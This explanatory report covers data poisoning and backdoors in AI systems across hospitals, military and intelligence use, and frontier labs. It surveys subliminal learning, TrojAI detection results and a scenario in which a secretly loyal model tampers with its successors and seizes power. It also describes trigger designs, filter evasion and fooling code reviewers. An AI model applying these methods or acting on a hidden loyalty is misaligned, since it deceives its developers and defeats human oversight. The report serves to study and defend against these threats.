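Alina Oprea, one of the researchers behind the warfarin attack, is fairly relaxed about safety-critical systems. The Economist's *Digital poisons* reports her view that developers usually train these systems on closed data sets curated and labelled by people, who would notice poisoned data. Her argument is convincing for crude attacks, such as a white square on a scan. It is less convincing for a wrong label on an ambiguous scan, which looks like an honest disagreement between radiologists, and human curation doesn't help if the labeller is the attacker.

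Abtahi and colleagues expect that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice that a model in use was corrupted, and three to five years if the model allocates organs for transplant. These figures are expert judgement, since there are no real cases to measure, but simple arithmetic supports the idea that detection would be slow. Suppose that a hospital finds 30 cancers a year in one group of patients and that its software normally misses 10 per cent of them, or three. If the software starts missing 40 per cent, the hospital will see 12 missed cancers and investigate. If it starts missing 20 per cent, the hospital will see about six, but a sound model would miss six or more in about 7 per cent of years by chance. Staff also learn of most misses only when the patient comes back with a larger tumour.

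Comparing records from several hospitals would give an answer sooner. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws in the US and Europe discourage this, though they concede that both allow it for security under certain conditions. They also suggest running older versions of a model, or a competitor's product, on the same scans and asking radiologists to review those where the results differ. Nobody has tested this in a hospital, and it would fail if the older version had learned from the same bad records.

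Clinicians limit the harm most where they soon get an independent reading. Patients on warfarin, for example, have regular blood tests that show how quickly their blood clots. The median patient in the warfarin data needed about 30 milligrams a week. A 139 per cent rise would take that to about 72, which a doctor or pharmacist should question. If they didn't, the next blood test would probably show the problem. The large changes in the experiment are therefore easier to catch than small ones, but even a small dosing error should be corrected after a few tests.

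A missed cancer produces no such signal. If a radiologist reads every scan before seeing the software's result, a poisoned model does little damage. If the software sets the order in which a radiologist reads the scans, patients it wrongly marks as healthy wait longer. If the hospital uses it to replace a second reader, some of those patients may not get a diagnosis until they have symptoms. A person who asks a chatbot at home whether a vaccine is safe has no clinician checking the answer.

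## Military and intelligence AI

The motive for corrupting training data is probably stronger in military and intelligence AI than in any other field. An army's opponents would gain a great deal if its AI failed at the right moment, and they employ people whose job is deception, whereas few people would gain from making a hospital's model misread a scan. But there is less public evidence of it than in any other field, and no government appears to have confirmed that anyone has poisoned a military model.

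An opponent's access to training data depends on the kind of system. Recognition models pick out objects such as vehicles and ships in satellite, radar and other sensor data. Analysis tools use commercial language models to search, summarise and draft. The Pentagon already offers such models to its staff through GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov. Operators retrain a third kind of model during a conflict, using what their sensors have just recorded.

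### What the camera sees

To train a recognition model, analysts label the objects in thousands of pictures. The military usually takes the pictures itself, and the analysts are its own staff or work for a supplier with defence customers. An outsider therefore can't easily add a file to the training data, but an opponent can influence the data by choosing what to put in front of the camera.

Armies have long used decoys. In 1944, the US Army used inflatable tanks in France to mislead German observers. If analysts today labelled images of such decoys as tanks, a model trained on those images would learn to associate the decoys' appearance with tanks.

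An opponent can also corrupt the data without fooling any analyst. Suppose a country always parades its missile launchers with a white stripe along the side. Analysts label every launcher correctly, and the model learns to identify a launcher as a long vehicle with a white stripe. Before a war, the country paints over the stripes, and the model may then miss the launchers. The pictures are genuine, so a hash or digital signature wouldn't reveal the problem. ExecutiveGov cites a similar scenario from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an enemy changes how its vehicles look in the images used for training.

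Models also learn such shortcuts by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. A model that has seen launchers only at parades might associate them with city streets and miss one in a forest.

Rare equipment makes this easier because few pictures of it exist. A country may own only a few dozen launchers and keep them in sheds most of the year. Suppose a training set of a million pictures includes 400 of one type of launcher, all taken at four parades. The country staged all four parades, so it could put its stripe in all 400 pictures, which are only 0.04 per cent of the set. Developers can add computer-generated pictures, but these will also have the stripe if the developers copy it from the photographs.

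Later training corrects the fault only if it includes launchers without the stripe. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, because developers often test on pictures set aside from the same collection. Comparing different sensors helps more, since radar images, for instance, don't show paint.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that a poisoned model could overlook enemy forces or cause troops to fire on their own side. Hershkovitz worries especially about satellites, because it is hard to verify what they photographed and a fault might go unnoticed for months. The concern is fair, but aircraft or agents on the ground can sometimes check the results, so the claim that human observers and other sensors can't is too strong.

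In an experiment by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, stickers made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Hershkovitz cites the experiment in the primer to show how a small mark can activate hidden poisoning, but nobody had poisoned the models involved. The experiment shows that camouflage can fool a soundly trained model, which is a separate problem.

### Commercial models in secret work

An agency that adopts a commercial language model inherits the faults in the model's training data. Hershkovitz calls this a "one-to-many" risk, since a single corrupted data set or model can affect every system built on it. An adversary could therefore influence a classified system without breaking into a classified network.

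The 250-document experiment only made fairly small models produce gibberish, and nobody has published a figure for how many documents a subtler change to a frontier model would take. If an attacker made such a change, the agency's own fine-tuning might not remove it, and tests of general ability would probably miss it.

However, a state that wants to reach one ministry this way has to poison a product that many millions of people use. A trigger common enough to come up in military work may also come up in a student's essay, and the developer may then find the backdoor. The attacker could reduce that risk by using a term that only the ministry uses, such as a secret code name, but probably doesn't know one.

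Planting false information is a more practical way to attack intelligence analysts than a backdoor. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems rely on many of the same public sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from one of these sources, human review is less independent than it seems, because an analyst who checks the answer may find the same source and take it as confirmation.

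An agency can block its AI systems from retrieving pages from known propaganda sites, such as those of the Pravda network. It also has informants, intercepted messages and satellite pictures, so it is most at risk on subjects it follows only through public sources, such as the politics of a small country where it has no staff.

The harm depends on the task, ranging from embarrassment over a wrong date in a speech to a false claim in a warning of an imminent attack, which could contribute to a war. The risk also grows when a model can act by itself. In May 2026, US and Australian agencies recommended using AI agents for lower-risk work first, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

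### Retraining during a war

A model that learns from current operations is the easiest of the three to corrupt, because the enemy supplies much of its data just by fighting. Suppose that a drone unit retrains its model every week, and that this week's pictures show 50 real rocket launchers. The enemy also sets out 30 decoys, which hurried analysts label as launchers:

30 / (50 + 30) = 37.5 per cent

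More than a third of the week's new training examples of launchers are now decoys, and the unit may waste ammunition on more decoys. The enemy can see within days whether the decoys are working, much as a spammer can see whether messages are getting past a mail filter.

The unit can also learn from its attacks, because a decoy doesn't explode like a launcher full of rockets. Analysts can then correct the labels, and next week's training can undo much of the damage. The unit can also require each new version of the model to pass a test on confirmed launchers and known decoys, though this won't help against a new kind of decoy.

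*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, calls for verifying a model every time it receives new data or user feedback. Such tests take time, and in a war, delaying an update for a week of testing could lead to more deaths than using an imperfect one.

The guidance also includes a rule that gradual change in a model's inputs suggests data drift, which happens as the world changes, while abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule is less reliable on a battlefield than in an office, because inputs can change overnight when snow falls or the enemy brings in a new vehicle. Hershkovitz also expects attackers to target supply and maintenance models with small errors that accumulate slowly and look like drift.

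### Faults that wait for a crisis

Criminals usually want to be paid soon, but a state that expects a crisis in five years can plant a fault now. The state would want the fault to do nothing until the crisis, because an early failure might expose it, so a backdoor suits this purpose well.

Hershkovitz suggests several possible triggers, including a pattern on enemy vehicles and a kind of radio interference that occurs only in a conflict. Peacetime tests would never include them. When the model did fail, the failure might look like an ordinary error, so the victim might not know it had been attacked, let alone by whom. Hershkovitz argues that this also weakens deterrence, since a government can't threaten retaliation for an attack it hasn't noticed.

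This explains why a state might want a dormant fault, but the state would find it hard to rely on one. Armed forces replace their models. If they do so once a year, and a fault has an even chance of surviving each time, the chance that it lasts five years is

0.5^5 ≈ 3 per cent

The real chance could be much higher, because corrupted pictures that remain in an archive can affect each new model trained on it. But the attacker usually can't test the fault on a classified system, and few generals would base an invasion on an untested weapon. A state might still plant many such faults, if each takes few resources, and treat any that work as a bonus.

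Hershkovitz notes that the mere suspicion of poisoning may lead commanders to overrule a system or abandon it. An adversary might therefore put a sound model out of use by spreading a convincing rumour that it had been poisoned.

### Closed data and human decisions

Armed forces have some protections that most developers lack. They keep much of their data on closed networks, and the people who handle it have passed security checks. These checks can fail, as they did with Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow for nine years.

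Ames was a thief, though, and most known cases of disloyal staff at AI companies also involve theft. Only one of the insider incidents that Reese and colleagues list involves sabotage. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly interfered with a model's training by altering code.

Forces can also test a model on equipment they own or have captured. This is a better test than more pictures from the same parades, but it doesn't cover an opponent's newest weapons, which are the ones a force most needs to recognise.

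Finally, people often decide what to do with a model's output. A 2023 US directive required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Someone who looks at a picture the model has flagged can see that the supposed launcher is a bus, but they can't correct mistakes in pictures they never see.

Checking a sample of the unflagged pictures helps only a little. If the model misses 10 launchers a day, each in a different picture, and analysts check a random 1 per cent of the unflagged pictures, they will find one missed launcher every ten days on average. They would find more by concentrating on places where launchers are likely to be.

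### Searching for backdoors

TrojAI was the largest public attempt to find out whether a buyer can detect a backdoor in a finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020. It focused on finished models because organisations often get models from outside without seeing the training data. NIST and its partners built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote programs to tell them apart. NIST then tested these programs on models the teams hadn't seen.

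The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces one particular output. For example, a small patch that makes a model call every traffic sign a speed limit strongly suggests a backdoor.

The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion in five of the tests. The score is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

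| Type of model | Date of test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are good, but the programs would be less useful in practice. A program that scores 0.91 might catch about 70 per cent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of clean ones. In one of TrojAI's collections, half the models had backdoors, so most of the program's alarms would be correct. But if an agency screened 1,000 models and only one had a backdoor, the program would raise about 100 false alarms and might still miss the backdoored model.

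The perfect score for language models also gives limited reassurance, and Reese and colleagues themselves call these models a "security crisis". The backdoors in that test made a model with 7 billion parameters produce a fixed sentence. One of the winning programs tried each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer, because the model tended to complete the planted sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. This method would presumably fail on a backdoor that made a model underestimate an enemy's strength in different words each time.

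The team also tested 12 language models whose backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time. Four programs had earned perfect scores on the original test, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on these models. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and most programs' scores dropped only slightly in a similar test on models that answer questions about a text. Still, an attacker who expects many opportunities may accept a backdoor that works half the time.

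Programs often did poorly on models unlike those they had been built for. When Reese and colleagues ran the programs from three rounds of image tests on one another's models, one team's program did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. Another team's later programs worked on a wider range of models. Moving from images to text took a lot of new work. The programme did not cover speech models, advanced reasoning models, AI agents or language models with more than 7 billion parameters, which leaves out most of what an agency would now want to buy.

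Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. In a test on traffic-sign models, the best method compared the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 clean ones, and reduced the attack success rate to 7 per cent. A related test gave worse results when the clean pictures showed a different subject, which could hinder a force that has few trustworthy pictures of a rare weapon.

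### Official guidance

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the joint guidance to defence suppliers and owners of national security systems, among others. Much of the guidance is about tracking changes to data. It advises organisations to sign their original data, have everyone who revises it sign the revision, and record the changes in a log that nobody can rewrite. These measures make it harder for an insider to alter a label unnoticed, but they don't protect against misleading data from a staged parade.

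The guidance also tells buyers to ask for assurance that a foundation model's training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer that never checked its data could honestly give this assurance, though NSA and its partners add that developers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work.

Some of the guidance needs updating. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. But in the 250-document experiment five months later, more clean data barely weakened a backdoor.

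In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including Japan and South Korea, published broader advice in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). They recommend keeping outside data on an isolated system until it has passed tests, and training several models on different data to see whether one behaves oddly. Comparing the models could expose a fault in one supplier's data, but not a fault present in all the data.

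The 2026 advice also says that earlier joint reporting "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. It links to the 2025 guidance, which doesn't establish this because it describes attack methods and researchers' demonstrations but identifies no incident. The agencies may know of cases they can't publish.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Hershkovitz says that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and cites four documented cases, none of which involves a military model. Two, the altered warfarin records and the attacks on Wikipedia and LAION, were researchers' demonstrations. The other two are Tay and the Pravda network, and it is unclear how much either changed what a model learned.

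The cases show that people try to corrupt AI systems and that some methods work in experiments. Hershkovitz's claims about targeting, intelligence assessments and dormant faults are projections. Israel's defence ministry and its National Cyber Directorate supported the project, so the primer may be a good guide to what officials fear, but it doesn't show that any of this has happened.

Secrecy makes the lack of confirmed cases hard to interpret. An army that found a backdoor would have good reasons to keep quiet, since by announcing it the army would alert the attacker that the backdoor no longer worked and reveal its own vulnerability to everyone else. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some army has found a poisoned model, leaving aside any that remain undetected. If armies would publish such a discovery one time in ten, the absence of any report should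 lower that estimate only to about 47 per cent, but if they would publish it eight times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent.

Secrecy also makes it harder for others to protect themselves. If one army finds a backdoor in a commercial model and tells nobody, its allies may keep using the model.

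## Frontier models that help to build their successors

Unlike an army that only uses a corrupted language model, a developer that uses one to build its next model may end up with a second corrupted model, which may then help to build a third.

Models now help to train their successors. They write code, which can include the programs that filter data and run the training. They also produce synthetic data, as GPT-5.4 did for GPT-5.5, and grade answers in place of human judges. In any of these roles, a fault in the older model can reach the newer one without further tampering. In the catastrophic case, the fault is a hidden loyalty to a person or a state, and each model helps to pass it on until every system their developer makes has it.

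### How much of the work models do

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Reviewers who can't keep up are more likely to approve a bad change.

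The work has not sped up as much as these figures might suggest. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called its research significantly faster with AI but did not yet believe that it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Simple arithmetic shows how both claims can be true. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go

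1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast

Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real figure could be higher. An earlier risk report, from February, relied partly on a staff survey. METR, which evaluates AI systems, doubts such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks a possible large speed-up before AI research is fully automated. Whether successors inherit faults depends less on speed than on how much of the work nobody checks closely, which none of these figures measure.

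### Owls in the numbers

A model can inherit traits from the model that generated its training data, even after developers read the data and remove anything suspicious. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded the 23 to 38 per cent of outputs that broke the required format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the rest. After fine-tuning, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

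Program code and worked mathematics could also carry a trait. The team made some teachers broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on the kind of faulty data described earlier. These teachers passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect required the teacher and student to share a base model or behave very similarly, and most attempts to produce it with unrelated models failed.

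A toy model with invented rules shows why. It has two adjustable numbers, u and v, both starting at 0. When asked to continue a sequence it writes 2u + v, and its liking for owls is u + v. Someone makes the teacher love owls by raising u and v to 1. The teacher's liking for owls is now 2, but the number it writes has also changed, from 0 to 3. The student starts at 0 and learns only to write 3. Training moves u twice as far as v, because u affects the answer twice as much, and the student ends at u = 1.2 and v = 0.6:

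2 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 3 (the number it learned to write)

1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 (its liking for owls)

The student has picked up nine-tenths of the teacher's liking for owls by training on a number. A student with a different base writes u − v instead. Training it to write 3 gives u = 1.5 and v = −1.5, so its liking for owls is still 0.

Cloud's team proved a general version of the first case, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If the two models share a base, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The proof gives the direction of this movement but not its size, so it doesn't establish whether the trait would be noticeable.

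### What filtering misses

Numbers are unusual training data for a chatbot, so Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences to test whether a teacher model passes its preferences on to students. The teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano told to love a certain animal, paraphrased sentences on subjects such as microscopes. The team kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for accuracy and that contained no words connected with the animal. When the teacher was told to love dolphins, its students chose them 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The increase was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. The effect for owls was too small to distinguish from chance.

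The team then had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults to dolphins. Its student models still chose dolphins 18 points more often. Removing praise of dolphins from the data, or adding criticism, would therefore not have helped.

Another approach is to estimate which examples pushed a model towards a behaviour and remove them. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In one model, removing the highest-ranked examples eliminated a preference for dogs, but it worked much less well for elephants. In another model, it hardly worked except for dogs. The team found no consistent explanation. These methods also require the developer to know which behaviour to look for, and a developer who suspects a hidden fault usually doesn't know what that behaviour is.

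Egan and colleagues propose a way to avoid this problem. The developer has the suspect teacher write several data sets on different tasks and fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each. The tasks change the copies in different ways, but a trait of the teacher should change them all similarly. The method finds the direction of change that the copies share most consistently. Amplifying that direction made the copies mention the animal in answers about other subjects, and subtracting it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

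That is the most promising defence so far, though the team tested it only on animal preferences. The method always finds some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. Exaggerating a loyalty that is triggered only by a password might not reveal it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that a changed training method, liminal training, reduced the transfer while preserving much of the useful learning.

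There is also evidence that the problem is smaller than it looks. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional parameters and disappeared when the team trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the prompt used in training and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent for the original model.

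The word "artifact" may be too dismissive, since many companies adapt models with LoRA. It is also unclear whether the result covers the strongest demonstrations, which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. But a laboratory that trains all of a model's parameters has less reason to worry about subliminal transfer than the owl experiment alone suggests.

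### Ten generations

A developer that uses data from each model to build the next needs to know whether a trait grows or fades over generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the teacher generated. They trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations. They ran three of these chains.

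The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to twenty questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never did in 300 answers. If every generation had lost as much as the first, almost nothing would have remained:

0.556^10 ≈ 0.3 per cent

The first step may have lost the most because it was the only one to switch from text about owls to numbers.

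When tested without the system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models didn't mention an owl in any of their 180 answers. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' activity did. When the researchers added this difference to the original model's activity, that model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers, even without the prompt. So a test that finds no trace of a trait in one setting is poor evidence that the trait has gone.

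These chains were not typical, because the team chose two of the three teachers for the unusually large share of their output that passed the filter. Another teacher wrote mostly words, so little of its output survived and its chain never passed on the trait. Real successors also learn from many sources, not just one predecessor, and developers may train them from a new base. Such inheritance is therefore most likely within one generation of models, when a developer fine-tunes a base on data from an earlier version of the same base.

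### Traits in the grades

A model can also influence another without writing any of its training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a neutral student model wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A judge model, prompted to have a preference such as loving cats, picked the best and worst of the five. Training the student on these choices with DPO made it like cats more, and training it on the reversed choices made it like them less. A second round sometimes strengthened the effect.

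The team chose the pairs by comparing the judge's scores with and without the instruction to love cats, which made the signal unusually clean. In practice, a judge's other preferences would dominate its scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) left those preferences in and used GRPO, the method described earlier for answers that a program can check. The student wrote numbers or made-up syllables, and a judge built from the student's base model scored them. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the judge's favourite animal measurably shifted the student's preference.

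The shifts were tiny. Kim and Choi illustrate their size with a change of about 7 per cent in the relative odds of two animals, which would turn an even chance into 51.7 per cent. In several set-ups the students' actual answers hardly changed. When the judge came from a different family of models, the experiment detected no transfer. However, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive writing did affect some students' answers.

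### Hidden loyalties

These models passed on their animal preferences unintentionally. *AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers a model that would pass on its traits deliberately. A model with a "sophisticated secret loyalty" would work for an attacker in many situations without a trigger, and would adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most severe long-term threat to the integrity of AI. Political bias is easier to find than such a loyalty, because evaluators can ask a model political questions until a pattern emerges.

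Banerjee and Aarne think a state is the likeliest culprit, since it would have the motive, money and patience. Insiders come next, from junior engineers who handle the data to executives who can override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. Terrorists might try, but probably lack the skill for more than crude attacks on public data. A misaligned AI system could also tamper with its successor for its own purposes. They consider criminals a minor threat because theft and ransom pay better, and the Mercor breach fits that view.

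It is less clear how anyone would create such a loyalty. Outsiders can reach public data but can't control what survives filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this route is precise enough. Insiders could reach the smaller private data sets used later in training. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that data that gives today's models a simple bias might produce a scheming loyalty in a more capable one. If so, archived poisoned text that does little harm now could do more when a more capable model is trained on it.

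Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough note, explains how one disloyal model could lead to a catastrophe. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become as good as human experts at AI research, and a company lets them do nearly all of it.
2. One of these systems has a secret loyalty, and it tampers with the next model's training so that the next model has it too.
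3. The process continues until all of the company's most powerful systems share the loyalty.
4. Those systems seize power for whoever planted it.

Forethought thinks the catastrophic risk begins when AI can do expert-level AI research. While people do most of this research, a model loyal to an attacker has few opportunities to interfere, and even a successful attack corrupts only one product. Once models do nearly all of it, the loyalty can spread to systems much more capable than the one the attacker corrupted.

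The subliminal learning experiments support only part of this argument. They show that a trait can pass through data that looks harmless, but the preference for owls faded over the generations and depended on the models sharing the same base model. A disloyal model could deliberately pass on its loyalty by any method that worked, so neither limit would necessarily stop it. But it would have to plan and conceal the tampering, which no model in those experiments did.

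### Reasons for doubt

Banerjee and Aarne accept that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, and Forethought expects catastrophic attacks to require much more capable AI. These assessments may soon be out of date. When Forethought published its note in January 2026, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research by the company's measure. That share rose to a quarter within months, though Claude worked under supervision and was still far from doing nearly all of the research alone.

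No one has reported a hidden loyalty in a real model. The closest case Banerjee and Aarne cite involves a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. They report that in 2025 he placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, one person with no inside access planted a working backdoor in a major model. But the model did not pursue anyone's interests or try to influence its successor.

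Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that laboratories have many chances to notice. They test a model repeatedly during training, and their own staff use it every day. Suppose that a disloyal model has to make 20 suspicious changes to pass on its loyalty, and that reviewers have only a 5 per cent chance of catching each one:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent

The reviewers would probably catch at least one, but they would still have to recognise it as sabotage, and a bad line of code usually looks like a mistake. The calculation also holds only if each check is independent. If the company saves time by having copies of the same model review the code, those copies may share its loyalty and approve all 20 changes.

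### Records, locks and audits

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep tamper-proof records of where all training data came from, including which model wrote each synthetic example. If a model later turned out to be corrupt, the developer could find everything it wrote. The records wouldn't show which examples did the damage, and results from Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that existing methods often can't identify them either. Complete records of a training run would also take an enormous amount of storage.

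Filtering faces a problem of scale. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of them raises the number an attacker needs to

250 / 0.001 = 250,000

Banerjee and Aarne estimate that this would still be only 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. An attacker who learned how the filter worked could need far less corrupted data. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise laboratories to keep their filters secret even from most of their own staff, though they admit that this may make the filters worse.

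Access controls include requiring several people to approve a change to the data or the release of a model, and checking that the model in use is the one the company tested. The check matters because an attacker could replace a sound model with a corrupt one, which Forethought suspects leading companies can't yet reliably prevent. Such controls are common in other areas of security, but they slow down work and offer less protection against an executive with the authority to waive them.

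The two organisations seem to disagree about audits. Forethought thinks that testing a model's behaviour would probably reveal a secret loyalty today, while Banerjee and Aarne think it is unlikely to. The organisations disagree less about loyalties that depend on a password, which Forethought also expects audits to have great difficulty finding. Examining a model's internals may help, but TrojAI's detectors were unreliable on unfamiliar models, and none of those models was hiding a plan.

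Since every check before release can fail, Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to limit what a model may do unsupervised and to monitor it in use. They suggest that governments buy from several developers and have the models check one another's work. A laboratory could apply the same idea to training by using a grader from another model family. Kim and Choi's failure to detect transfer between families is some evidence that this would help, but they tested very small models and slight preferences. The laboratory would also be relying on a competitor's model, and it would know even less about that model's training data than about its own.
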